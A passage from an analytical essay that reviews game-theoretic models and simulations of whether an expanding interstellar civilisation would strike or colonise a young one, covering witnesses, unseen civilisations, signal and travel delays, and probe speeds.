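The two sides may not be able to bargain either. Dam summarises models by Robert Powell and Colin Krainin in which a declining state fights a rising one when the shift in power in each period is greater than what the two would save by not fighting. Suppose two states divide 100 units in each period and a war would waste 10 of them. The declining state can accept a settlement if it loses 5 units a period to the shift, but will fight if it loses 30, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep honouring today's terms. Such a settlement would be very difficult to reach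 with a young civilisation that went from harmless to dominant between one exchange of messages and the next.

Kuusela and Roy's model rules out even a message as simple as "I am not a threat", though they acknowledge that civilisations might be able to send one. Their other simplifications mostly favour the attacker. In the model, attacks are instantaneous at any distance, a stronger attacker always destroys its target, and no third party can intervene.

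The attacker also gains no territory, energy or matter. With an attack reward of 0 or less, the best any civilisation can do is avoid losses, so the overtaking experiment tests attacks motivated by fear rather than by a desire to expand. The runs with a positive attack reward are closer to a model of expansion if the reward represents plunder, and in those runs the strong side attacked constantly whether or not its neighbour was catching up. But it could collect the same reward repeatedly from a civilisation it had just destroyed, whereas an expansionist civilisation can take a planet only once.

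### More civilisations, with territory

*Dark Forest Theory* includes two simulations with many civilisations. In the first, a hundred civilisations pass on their strategies to offspring, with occasional mutations. With the default settings, the strategy of striking every civilisation found nearly died out, even though striking is the better choice at those settings in Ou's two-player theory. Most victims hadn't found the striker, so killing them removed few threats, while failed or visible strikes put the striker in danger.

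In the second simulation, civilisations grow, hold territory, share resources where their territories overlap, and use Ou's formulas to decide when to strike. A civilisation's capability occasionally jumps fivefold. Of the civilisations they found, the non-hostile ones struck 68 per cent of those at most a fifth of their own size, 1 per cent of their peers, and none that were larger. Typically, 13 per cent of newcomers survived for a hundred steps. When Ou removed growth and made all civilisations equal, 87 per cent survived and none struck first.

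Strikes were about as common when there were no hostile neighbours. But without sudden jumps in capability, the share of finds that ended in a strike fell from 36 to 18 per cent. This gives some support to the idea that strong civilisations strike weak ones because of what the weak ones may become.

The result also depends on the penalty for striking being very small. The default penalty is 0.05 per cent of the loss from extinction. At 5 per cent, strikes almost stopped. Kuusela and Roy's weakly universalist civilisations face a penalty of 10 per cent, but still attacked in some runs when they feared being overtaken by a neighbour that might act at random or turn out to be selfish.

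In Ou's simulation, a civilisation that destroys an overlapping neighbour can gain access to more resources, but its decision formula does not include that gain. It strikes out of fear, and any benefit to its growth is a side effect.

### Simulations in which attackers take something

Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024) use the Unity game engine to simulate colonisation among 200 planets in a galaxy. Linked equations describe how each planet's population, environment and technology affect one another. When a civilisation passes set thresholds, it starts sending expeditions to the nearest planet. If that planet is inhabited, a Lanchester model determines the outcome of the battle.

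Lanchester models, named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester, calculate how quickly two forces wear each other down. In the best-known version, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies still fighting. With *x* invaders and *y* defenders,

d*x*/d*t* = −*by* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*,

where *a* and *b* are the rates at which one invader and one defender destroy opponents. The quantity *ax*<sup>2</sup> − *by*<sup>2</sup> stays constant throughout the battle, so the invaders win if *ax*<sup>2</sup> is greater than *by*<sup>2</sup> at the start.

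Suppose 10,000 invaders face a million defenders. To win, each invader has to be more than 10,000 times as effective as a defender. If the defenders' weapons become twice as effective, the required advantage doubles to 20,000. If the number of defenders doubles instead, it quadruples to 40,000. An expander that means to occupy a planet therefore has a reason to come early even if its technological lead is secure. In Kuusela and Roy's simulation, by contrast, numbers don't matter and the slightest technological lead guarantees victory.

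Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer describe three possible outcomes for a galaxy with two civilisations, but do not say how often each one occurs. Their model cannot show whether colonising a young neighbour first is rational, because every expedition must go to the nearest planet. A simulated civilisation cannot compare an inhabited planet with an empty one further away, or target a neighbour because it expects that neighbour to overtake it.

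*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which attackers can also plunder their victims. Language models direct civilisations with pacifist, militarist or isolationist outlooks, and in some runs news takes several rounds to arrive. Militarist civilisations attacked weaker ones even when their information was out of date, but often prepared first if the other side was equally developed.

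In one listed decision, a militarist civilisation hoping to gain resources targeted Earth because it had the weakest military of the civilisations found so far. Xue and colleagues state that militarists attack weaker civilisations because of a hard-coded doctrine, so the simulation provides almost no evidence about what an agent would choose if it weighed the gains and risks for itself.

### What a model of preventive colonisation would need

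*Investigating Fermi paradox* (2025), a project outline from the European Space Agency, says that current research largely leaves out competition and cooperation during expansion. It proposes to study them with simulated populations that have limited resources and different strategies for cooperating. To test Naudé's argument, such a simulation would also have to let an expander choose whether to strike a young civilisation, colonise its planet, surround it, or ignore it and settle empty systems.

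In the model, a captured planet should help the expander build more ships, and an expedition should use up resources that could have gone elsewhere. The model would need to value the planet separately from the stars its inhabitants might claim later, since the case for acting early rests mostly on those stars. It would also need to include several possible futures for the inhabitants, such as staying at home, spreading peacefully and attacking. Otherwise, the danger that is supposed to justify the takeover would be built into the model.

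A simulation would have to let conquest fail, or succeed only after wrecking the planet, and holding the planet afterwards should require continuing effort. Ships and news would also have to take time to arrive. *On social simulation in 4D relativistic spacetime* (Lai, 2022) provides the mathematics and open-source software for simulating agents under that constraint.

The simulation would need separate settings for fear and the desire for resources. Switching off fear would show whether an expander takes an inhabited planet for its resources alone. Setting the value of resources to zero would show whether fear leads to colonisation or only to strikes.

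## Witnesses and civilisations not yet seen

In all of Kuusela and Roy's experiments, two civilisations know each other's positions and have the universe to themselves. They accept that a real civilisation would not have this knowledge, and suggest that future models should leave civilisations uncertain about who else exists. An expander that has found one young civilisation may have missed others, and an unseen civilisation could do any of the following:

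- punish the expander for an attack, which the earlier inequality counts as *rL*
- protect the young civilisation, so that the attack fails
- help the expander, perhaps as a reward for restraint
- attack the expander whatever it does.

The last of these can reverse the decision. Dam gives an example in which an agent wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. Its neighbour will attack once regardless, and will keep attacking only if the agent strikes. With nobody else around, the agent can expect to survive 3.56 steps if it holds back and 3.34 if it strikes. If there is also an unseen enemy that soon begins to attack at every step, with an even chance of success each time, the agent can expect 2.62 steps if it holds back and 2.65 if it strikes. Striking is then slightly better because it makes the near future safer, and the agent is unlikely to survive long enough to face the greater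 danger that striking creates later.

### Revenge and witnesses

*MAD with Aliens?*, the Korhonen paper that Kuusela and Roy cite for the case against pre-emptive strikes, applies nuclear deterrence to civilisations in space. Korhonen argues for restraint mainly because the target may have become stronger than the attacker by the time the attack arrives, survivors may take revenge, and other civilisations may notice. Kuusela and Roy's model excludes all three possibilities. They add that a rational civilisation would not treat retaliation as a reason in itself to attack. But survivors would have a better motive than revenge, since they would have learned that somebody nearby is willing to exterminate them and may try again.

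The farther apart civilisations are, the older an attacker's information about its victim is when its fleet arrives. Korhonen calculates that a million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light-years apart. A signal takes 200 years to cross that distance and a fleet takes at least another 200, so the information would be at least 400 years old. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay is almost 900 years. An attacker can strike before its victim has spread into space if civilisations are close together, but many others are then near enough to see it. Greater distances reduce the number of witnesses but give the victim longer to prepare. An expander with a probe already close to the planet largely avoids this trade-off, because it can act quickly even where civilisations are rare.

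Survivors are a problem for an attacker because their population can recover quickly. Korhonen writes that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1 per cent a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. Recovery that fast requires growth of 2 per cent, and at 1 per cent it takes about 1,400 years, but either period is short for an attacker that plans millions of years ahead. The attacker could leave machines behind to hunt down survivors, though Korhonen considers this a serious extra burden. An expander that means to colonise the planet has to keep forces there anyway, so survivors are a stronger argument against striking than against colonising.

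Witnesses may be relatives of the victim or the attacker, such as colonies that have become independent. Korhonen thinks they are more likely to be relatives than unrelated aliens, because technological species are probably rare. An expander might therefore have most to fear from its own distant settlements, which could reasonably wonder whether it would attack them next.

A planet that looks weak might also be a trap. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilisation could watch over a real young civilisation, or build a decoy that imitates one, to draw out aggressors and destroy them. Even without a trap, appearances can mislead. A sixteenth-century raider who saw the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort might wrongly conclude that his galleon had nothing to fear. An attacker would need experience of fighting several kinds of aliens to judge them reliably, but if civilisations are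 common enough for that, there would also be others to witness its attack.

Korhonen combines these risks in one formula:

*P*<sub>punished</sub> = 1 − (*P*<sub>identified</sub> × *P*<sub>hit</sub> × *P*<sub>destroyed</sub> × *P*<sub>no witness</sub>).

The attacker avoids punishment only if it has identified all the essential targets, it hits them hard enough, this permanently ends the victim's ability to retaliate, and no other civilisation is both able and willing to intervene. If each of these conditions has a 95 per cent probability, the chance of punishment is 18.5 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 34 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the attacker would need to be about 99.75 per cent sure of each condition.

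The formula overstates the danger because it treats every failure as leading to punishment. If only half of failures led to punishment, the first figure would fall to about 9 per cent. That is still above the threshold in the earlier inequality. With an even chance of rivalry and a loss of 10,000 units from punishment, taking the young civilisation stopped being worthwhile at about 5 per cent.

Survivors of an attack might not be able to threaten a large expander with enough damage to deter it. Korhonen infers from nuclear strategy that a credible threat to destroy between 1 and 10 per cent of what an attacker has is enough. For comparison, the ten largest American cities held 7.9 per cent of the country's population. Survivors could easily make such a threat against a civilisation on one planet. A one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes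 of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. But an expander with a thousand inhabited planets would lose only 0.1 per cent of them if survivors destroyed one.

Korhonen's argument is mainly about the more vulnerable attackers, those confined to one or a few worlds, which he thinks are the likeliest to strike out of fear. He thinks starfaring civilisations have plenty of room and little to gain from attacking. He doubts that this galaxy contains civilisations that strip-mine everything in their path, because nobody has seen evidence of them. If one does exist, a few vengeful survivors would probably not deter it, though a powerful witness might.

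A witness also has to know whom to punish. *Colder Wars*, an essay on first strikes in space, argues that deterrence works on Earth partly because satellites can track a missile to its source and isotopes in the fallout can identify the country that made the bomb. In space, an attacker could push a comet from the outer reaches of the victim's own system towards the planet. It could also steal the comet from a third civilisation, so that the survivors would retaliate against the wrong one. The essay also describes automatic retaliation by a hidden fleet that listens for regular signals from home and attacks if they stop. But the fleet would still need to know where to go, and a young civilisation doesn't have one.

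This kind of secrecy helps an expander that only wants to strike. An expander that also settles the planet becomes the obvious suspect, even if it waits and claims to have found the planet empty.

### Whether one neighbour implies many

Jebari and Asker see unseen civilisations as a reason for peace. They are responding to the two-player game in which, as Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argued, mutual distrust could lead humanity and an alien civilisation to destroy each other. Their argument has three premises:

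1. If humanity observes a civilisation nearby, there are probably many others that it has not observed.
2. If there are many and humanity is still here, something may be preventing them from attacking.
3. If both sides therefore expect the other not to attack, they avoid the Hobbesian trap.

The first premise is plausible for humanity. Suppose astronomers think there is a 90 per cent chance that civilisations are very rare, which would give them a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one nearby, and a 10 per cent chance that civilisations are common, which would give them a 50 per cent chance. A single discovery would raise the probability that civilisations are common from 10 to 98 per cent. On an internet philosophy forum, RogueAI summarises a similar argument by the video maker Isaac Arthur. In this version, if there are many civilisations nearby, some may be more powerful than either of the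 two in contact, so both have to allow for the possibility that unseen civilisations are watching.

An expander may already have searched much more thoroughly, which weakens the inference. If it has examined a million systems and found one young civilisation, its best guess is about one per million systems. That would still mean about 10,000 among the 10<sup>10</sup> stars that Sandberg counts as possible targets in the galaxy, but few would be close enough to intervene soon. There could be many nearby only if most were hiding well.

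The second premise depends on whether unrestrained civilisations would have found the Earth by now. Suppose civilisations are initially as likely to be restrained as not. If unrestrained ones would have had only a 10 per cent chance of finding and destroying humanity so far, humanity's survival raises the probability of restraint from 50 to just 53 per cent. If that chance were 99 per cent, survival would raise the probability of restraint to 99 per cent. Humanity's survival is therefore better evidence of restraint among civilisations that search for living planets than among those that listen for radio.

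Survivors are also a biased sample. If hunters destroyed most young civilisations, the few that remained would all observe that nobody had attacked them. Ruins on other planets would be more informative, because successful attacks might leave them behind.

Jebari and Asker leave open what restrains the other civilisations. That may not matter much to two frightened civilisations that only need a reason to expect peace, but an expansionist civilisation or AI needs to know whether the same restraint would stop it too.

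| Why nobody has attacked the young civilisation | What this means for the expander |
|---|---|
| Powerful civilisations punish aggressors | Taking the planet is dangerous |
| Guardians protect young civilisations | An attack will probably fail, and may bring punishment |
| Interstellar attacks rarely work | An attack will probably fail, but the young civilisation is also less of a threat |
| The others are peaceful or uninterested | Nothing stops the expander |
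| The others have not found it | Nothing stops the expander, unless its arrival attracts them |

The second row is a version of the zoo hypothesis. According to Centauri Dreams, Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch have argued in *Nature Astronomy* that some form of this hypothesis may explain why we see no aliens in the solar system. Humanity's survival fits every row about equally well, so an expander cannot infer from it whether the expander itself is in danger.

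The third premise holds if the reassurance is strong enough. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side does better to wait if it puts the chance of the other striking below 20 per cent. Suppose a side starts at 30 per cent, then decides there is an even chance that some mechanism prevents all attacks. Its estimate falls to 15 per cent, so it waits. Both sides can reason this way without exchanging messages, which is useful because promises between them would be worthless. But each needs some confidence that the other has drawn the same conclusion.

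Even so, avoiding the trap does not settle whether the expander would colonise the young civilisation. A mechanism that restrains everyone would also restrain the young civilisation once it grew up, so the expander would have less reason to colonise it as a precaution. But the expander would still want more stars, and could act on that unless the mechanism also stopped it from taking them.

### Deciding without knowing who is there

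Dam reviewed sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, nine about civilisations and seven from conflict theory. He selected them by judgement and did not survey the whole literature. Ten consider only a fixed set of players. The other six allow for unseen agents, but only in simulations, informal arguments, or games where strikes and replies are instantaneous. Dam sorts their models by what unseen agents can do.

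| Unseen agents | Examples | When an agent can be sure that one course is at least as good as another |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis; Kuusela and Roy | When the facts about the known players favour it |
| They attack, but not in reply to what the agent does | One of Navarro and Pereau's games | When it is at least as good over the whole period and every shorter one, however the neighbour might meet its end |
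| They can reply to what the agent does | Korhonen; Yu; Ou's simulations | Once replies have time to arrive, only when the agent knows that the other course would destroy it |

Dam places the real universe in the third row. Naudé's game trees, which are not among the sixteen, would belong in the first.

In Dam's own model, an agent, V, has located a neighbour, U. V chooses to strike U, collaborate with it or do neither, and keeps to that course for a first step and *n* later ones. Each step is long enough for a nearby agent to reply. V wants to survive as long as possible, so Dam measures a course by how many steps V can expect to reach, counting the first.

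The list of agents, which Dam calls the roster, is "open", meaning that nobody can know it is complete. Any agent takes up space and is warmer than absolute zero, so others could in principle detect it, but they can't be certain they have detected every agent nearby.

Suppose that one course would be better than another if no unseen agent acted, and that V does not know either course to be fatal. Dam proves that the first course remains better under every belief that gives unseen agents a probability of acting of at most *w*, exactly when

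*w* ≤ *m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

Here "acting" means attacking V, striking U or helping V. The other symbols are:

- *m*, the number of extra steps V can expect from the better course if no unseen agent acts
- *a*, the chance that V survives a step in which nobody attacks or helps it
- *n*, the number of later steps, which must be at least two.

The term *a*(*n* − 1) measures how much difference unseen agents could make. Nobody attacks V in the first step, and an attack in the second takes effect only in the third, so either course gives V more than 1 + *a* steps, though possibly only slightly more. No course can give more than 1 + *a* + *a*(*n* − 1), which V would approach if helpers made it almost certain to survive from then on. In the worst case for the better course, unseen agents attack V if it takes that course and help it if it takes the other, so the better course gives V almost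 *a*(*n* − 1) fewer steps. If unseen agents act this way with probability *w*, the better course's expected advantage is more than (1 − *w*)*m* − *wa*(*n* − 1). Setting this expression equal to zero gives the threshold.

Dam's example is a neighbour that V knows will attack in every later step. V has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a step without attacks. Each of U's attacks has a 99 per cent chance of destroying V, and each of V's strikes has a 90 per cent chance of destroying U. With two later steps, the values are:

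- If V does neither, it is there for the first step and has a 0.9 chance of reaching the second. Its chance of reaching the third is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.008. It can expect 1.91 steps.
- If V strikes, it will probably destroy U before U can attack, so its chance of reaching the third step rises to 0.73. It can expect 2.63 steps.

The margin, *m*, is 0.722, and the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445. So even against a known aggressor, the case for striking is secure only if V puts the chance that an unseen agent will act at 44.5 per cent or less. The table covers longer periods and gives a separate threshold for the case in which V can rule out help.

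| Later steps | Margin, *m* | Most that unseen agents could add, *a*(*n* − 1) | Threshold | Threshold if nobody helps V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The fall is steep because a helper might be very powerful. Over two hundred steps, V gains only about seven steps by striking, because it would probably die of something else soon. A helper that could keep V alive almost indefinitely would be worth far more. If help could raise V's chance of surviving each step from 90 per cent to at most 95, the threshold over two hundred steps would be about 30 per cent instead of 4.

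Above the threshold, striking may still be the better choice, but V can no longer justify it from facts about U alone. It must also state what it expects unseen agents to do. If V believes that they always attack the neighbour's enemies, it will reach a different answer than if it believes that they never notice the strike.

The threshold also depends on how soon an unseen agent could reply. If V could be sure that none was near enough to reply before the third later step, the threshold over six later steps would rise from 39.8 to 52.5 per cent. Dam argues that V cannot be sure of this, though it may have good reason to think it likely.

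An expander has much less reason to strike a young civilisation than to strike a known aggressor. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that U will behave like the aggressor, and it otherwise does nothing, then over two later steps the margin falls to 0.072 and the threshold to about 7 per cent. An expander that is hard to destroy has even less reason to strike for survival. If U is certain to attack but each attack has only a 1 per cent chance of destroying V, the threshold is 0.8 per cent.

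Collaboration can be more robust than a strike. Suppose U collaborates if V does and otherwise does nothing, and that mutual collaboration guarantees V's survival through each later step in which nobody attacks it. Over sixty later steps, the threshold for collaborating rather than doing neither is about 46 per cent. If V can rule out help from unseen agents, that threshold rises to 85 per cent, while the threshold for a strike stays below 50 per cent.

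Unseen agents can also make striking a better choice. In what Dam calls displacement, V has two unseen enemies, one strong and one weak, and each can attack only once. If V does nothing, only the strong enemy knows where it is. Attacking V is worth 0.891 to that enemy and attacking somebody else is worth 0.847, so it attacks V. If V strikes U, it reveals itself to the weak enemy, which attacks first with a 10 per cent chance of success. Because V may already be gone, attacking it is now worth only 0.803 to the strong enemy, which attacks somebody else instead. Over seven steps, V can expect to survive for 1.97 steps if it does nothing and 4.87 if it strikes.

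The strong enemy changes its mind only if its other target happens to be worth between 0.803 and 0.891, so this example is a poor reason to expect strikes to protect anyone. But it does refute the assumption that witnesses can only count against an attack.

### When the agent wants resources

Dam's theorem is about agents that want to survive as long as possible. He also considers "hostile" agents, which value the destruction of others' abilities, and shows that they can be sure of even less when they decide. An expander that wants resources is neither kind. It might prefer holding 2,000 systems for a million years to holding 1,000 for 1.5 million, because it would get more total use from them, whereas an agent that cared only about survival would choose the longer period. Dam's three courses of action also leave out colonising and surrounding, and a strike in his model brings V no resources.

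The reasoning behind his formula can be adapted, but this needs a separate argument about what unseen agents could do to the expander's holdings. Let *M* be the number of systems an expander would gain by taking a young civilisation if nobody else acted. Let *B* be the largest number of systems by which unseen civilisations could make taking it worse than leaving it alone. If the expander values every system equally, taking the young civilisation has the higher expected value whenever the probability that unseen civilisations act is below *M* / (*M* + *B*).

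Suppose *M* is 1,000. The threshold is about 9 per cent if unseen civilisations could leave the expander 10,000 systems worse off, and 0.1 per cent if they could leave it a million worse off. If they could leave it at most 100 systems worse off, the threshold is 91 per cent, far above the limit of 50 per cent that Dam proves for survival.

That limit exists because, in his model, the time V can gain when no unseen agent acts is always less than the time unseen agents could add or take away. Gains in resources are not limited in this way. If a widely spread expander stood to gain thousands of systems and unseen civilisations could destroy only a few, it could expect them to act and still come out ahead. Even a small chance that a much stronger civilisation will intervene can outweigh the gain, but a threat from weak witnesses may not, however many there are.

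## Distance and speed: whether the expander can arrive in time

An expander may have much to gain and no witnesses to fear, and still be too far away to act. Let *T* be the number of years between a young civilisation's first detectable signal and the start of its expansion. The signal needs *d*/*c* years to cross a distance *d*, where *c* is the speed of light. Ships that leave as soon as it arrives need another *d*/*v* years at speed *v*. They are in time only if the two add up to no more than *T*, so

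*d* ≤ *T* / (1/*c* + 1/*v*).

The table gives the greatest distance, in light-years, from which ships can arrive in time.

| Speed of ships | *T* = 100 years | *T* = 1,000 years | *T* = 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01*c* | 1 | 10 | 99 |
| 0.1*c* | 9 | 91 | 909 |
| 0.5*c* | 33 | 333 | 3,333 |
| 0.8*c* | 44 | 444 | 4,444 |
| 0.99*c* | 50 | 497 | 4,975 |

Even ships travelling at the speed of light could not arrive in time from more than *T*/2 light-years away (with *T* in years), because the signal that prompts them must first cover the same distance. Increasing ship speed from 0.1*c* to 0.8*c* makes the reachable volume almost 120 times as large, while going from 0.8*c* to 0.99*c* adds only about 40 per cent.

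*The Fermi Paradox revisited* (Wandel, 2022) uses the same formula with a *T* of 100 years, roughly the time since the first shortwave broadcasts that could leak into space. A probe sent in reply at 0.2*c* could have reached Earth by now only from within about 16 light-years. The paper also gives a rough formula for the chance that a civilisation lies within the limit. If the galaxy has 10,000 civilisations able to send probes and *T* is 1,000 years, the chance is just under 1 per cent for probes travelling at 0.1*c* and about 20 per cent at 0.8*c*.

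How soon an expander detects a young civilisation depends on the expander's receivers as well as the civilisation's signals. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculate how far away present-day instruments could detect present-day Earth. The instruments could pick up the radar that astronomers aim at planets and asteroids from 12,000 light-years away, transmissions to distant spacecraft from 65 light-years, and mobile phone networks from 4. The radar and spacecraft transmissions are beamed, so a listener would have to be in the beam to detect them. An expander with receivers no better than these might miss the first decades of a young civilisation's radio age.

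If the expander is well inside the limit, it need not hurry. At 50 light-years, the signal and a voyage at 0.8*c* together take about 113 years, which leaves almost 890 of the 1,000 years for watching. The case for leaving at once is strongest near the edge of the range, where a small error in estimating *T* also makes the voyage useless.

### Finding life early, or being there already

An expander that waits for radio signals before setting out would start much later than one that looks for signs of life. Oxygen built up in Earth's atmosphere about 2 billion years ago, and Zuckerman (2019), in *Why SETI Will Fail*, points out that anyone within a few hundred light-years with good space telescopes could have recognised Earth as a living planet ever since. A voyage of 1,000 years is short by comparison. *Past, Present and Future Stars that can see Earth* (2021) counts 1,402 objects, mostly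 stars, from which Earth can currently be seen passing in front of the Sun, which would help observers there identify life on Earth. Human radio waves have reached only 75 of the listed stars.

If the expander sets out when it detects oxygen on a planet, distance within the galaxy hardly matters, but it has many more planets to deal with. For illustration, Wandel assumes that one suitable star in ten has a living planet and that one living planet in a hundred produces intelligence. That would put about 4,000 living planets within 100 light-years, about 40 of them with intelligent species. Wandel therefore expects civilisations to save their probes for planets with signs of technology, whereas Zuckerman expects them to visit living planets out of curiosity and stay.

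Taking planets on signs of life alone also differs from the policy Naudé describes. A world of microbes or reptiles will probably never produce a rival, so the planet itself would have to be worth taking.

The other way around the limit is to have a probe near a planet before anyone on it builds a radio. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists threat assessment among the reasons for spreading self-replicating probes. A probe one light-year away could detect a signal and arrive within 11 years of its transmission, travelling at 0.1*c*. Lane's watchers each cover a region 100 light-years in radius, so at the same speed they could arrive up to 1,100 years after the transmission. They too might be late unless they moved closer in advance.

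Such a probe must also be free to act without permission from home. A report home and an order back take 2*d*/*c* years, so with a *T* of 1,000 years, the order would arrive too late if home is more than 500 light-years away. The expander has to decide beforehand what counts as a threat, then trust a machine to apply the rule perhaps millions of years later. The probe also might not be alone. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that several civilisations could each fill the galaxy with probes.

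An expander needs a long head start to place probes in advance, because crossing the galaxy at 0.1*c* takes about a million years. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan 2011) simulates when and where civilisations arise, and tests whether each could contact the next before that one can receive radio. In a crowded galaxy, the typical gap between one civilisation and the next was less than a million years. In a sparser galaxy, all thirty runs included a civilisation that arose before even a signal from its predecessor could reach it. But Forgan compares each civilisation only with the next, and allows that a single early, long-lived civilisation might still influence them all.

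### How fast a probe can travel

Energy is not much of an obstacle at moderate speeds. A one-tonne probe travelling at 0.1*c* has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules, which is less than humanity now uses in a day. Wandel mistakenly writes that accelerating such a probe to this speed would take more than 10,000 times the world's yearly energy production.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that one civilisation could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within its reach. They assume that the part of the probe that copies itself could weigh 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing a gram can build a tree. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, would give the probe its speed, so it would carry fuel only for stopping, which is harder. Power would come from a swarm of mirrors and generators around the Sun, which automated machines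 could build out of the planet Mercury in about 31 years.

| Braking rocket | Speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Sun's output needed to launch to all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The choice of rocket limits a probe's speed because the fuel needed rises steeply with speed. A probe using fission to stop a 30-gram payload from 0.99*c* would have to start out heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest part of the design. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the nearest galaxies.

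A single planet a few hundred light-years away is a much easier target, but a 30-gram probe cannot occupy it on arrival. The probe first has to land on something like an asteroid and build an industry. If that takes *b* years, the maximum range becomes (*T* − *b*) / (1/*c* + 1/*v*). Sandberg uses an estimate of about 40 years for putting a new system's resources to work. When *T* is 1,000 years and the probe travels at 0.8*c*, this cuts the range from 444 to 427 light-years. In 1980, the engineer Robert Freitas proposed a much more conservative design that would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself. With that probe, the range falls to 222 light-years.

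The technology that makes the expander fast would also shorten *T* once the young civilisation had it. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the launches could follow within decades of the first mine on Mercury. If a young civilisation reached that stage 200 years after its first signals, ships travelling at 0.8*c* would have to come from within 89 light-years, even if the expander needed no time to build them. Arriving slightly late would also matter more. A fleet that arrived ten years after a civilisation began spreading from star to star would have missed only a colony or two, but it could prevent almost none of the expansion if the civilisation had launched probes to every star at once.

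Humans are not close to this. Olson cites a plan to launch probes at 0.2*c* within about twenty years as a hint that practical speed limits may be high. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that the project, Breakthrough Starshot, is on hold and has no more funding. *Starshot is a success part I* (Benford 2026) replies that the first phase achieved its aim of looking for fatal flaws in the idea and checking whether they had credible solutions.

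Armstrong and Sandberg also apply the self-defence argument to the whole universe. Because launching takes so few resources, they argue, even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies does best to reach them first, if only to leave "police probes" that stop anyone else from expanding. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) finds that self-spreading machines moving at only 0.1*c* would have filled half the universe by now if more than about one galaxy in a million had produced them.

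Humanity's existence is evidence against probes that destroy young civilisations on sight, because sending probes everywhere would take so few resources that they would miss very few planets. It is weaker evidence against probes that do nothing until a civilisation tries to leave.

### Turning resources into speed

Sandberg's *Space races* explains how a rich expander could buy speed. Suppose a group has resources of mass *R* and can convert matter perfectly into energy. It makes a fraction *f* into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The probes' kinetic energy, (*γ* − 1)*fRc*<sup>2</sup>, must equal the energy available, (1 − *f*)*Rc*<sup>2</sup>, where *γ* is the factor by which clocks on the probes run slow. So *γ* = 1/*f*, and the speed is

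*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*<sup>2</sup>).

A group that turns half its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them can send them at 0.87*c*. A rival with twice the resources can build as many probes with a quarter of its resources and use the rest to launch them at 0.97*c*. Over 200 light-years, the rival's probes arrive 24 years earlier. The rival can do this for every target, so Sandberg concludes that it completely pre-empts the other group.

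The two groups must start together and know each other's plans, since a poorer group that launched in secret could send a few very fast probes to the best targets and win them. The result also rests on three other assumptions:

- Neither has reached a speed limit set by dust, radiation or braking. At the limit, extra resources buy only more attempts.
- Both have mature technology. Otherwise it can pay to wait for better ships. Over a distance *L*, a ship of speed *v*<sub>2</sub> that leaves *w* years after one of speed *v*<sub>1</sub> still arrives first if *L*(1/*v*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*v*<sub>2</sub>) is greater than *w*.
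- Nobody seizes what another group has already claimed.

An expander and a young civilisation start from different places, and however wealthy the expander is, it cannot travel faster than light. Suppose they are 100 light-years apart and launch at the same moment, the expander at 0.99*c* and the young civilisation at 0.5*c*. The young civilisation is first to every star within about 34 light-years on the side facing the expander and about 102 on the far side. At the local density of stars that Wandel quotes, 0.004 per cubic light-year, this region holds about 5,000 stars, far more than the 50 systems in the earlier example of a rival that could take little. To reach these stars first, the expander has to launch before the young civilisation does. But if it has enough warning to reach the young civilisation's planet in time, it can generally reach many of the surrounding stars in time too,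 and leave the planet alone.

Sandberg also finds that a group can reach a distant target sooner by stopping to gather resources first. In one example, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sets off at 0.83*c* for a target 200 light-years away and takes 240 years. The poorer group could manage only 0.55*c*, but if it first spends between 7 and 40 years harvesting nearby systems, it can arrive before its rival, in as little as 214 years. An expander that already holds thousands of systems has already gathered its resources, and could send its fastest ships from the outpost nearest the target.

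### What a latecomer loses

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2017), the published version of the 2016 paper, calculates the border between two civilisations that expand across the universe at the same speed. It assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that the two neither share nor fight. The border is then a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the latecomer.

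Olson's latecomer starts to expand just as it sees the other civilisation's expansion begin. By then, the other civilisation has been expanding for as long as its light took to arrive. If both civilisations expand at 0.9*c*, the earlier one's frontier has already crossed 90 per cent of the distance between them. The table applies Olson's formula to civilisations that begin 3 billion light-years apart.

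| Highest practical speed | Share of its uncontested volume that the latecomer keeps | Volume it ends up with, compared with the best case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3*c* | 55% | 21% |
| 0.6*c* | 27% | 85% |
| 0.75*c* | 16% | 100% |
| 0.9*c* | 6% | 67% |
| 0.99*c* | 0.6% | 9% |

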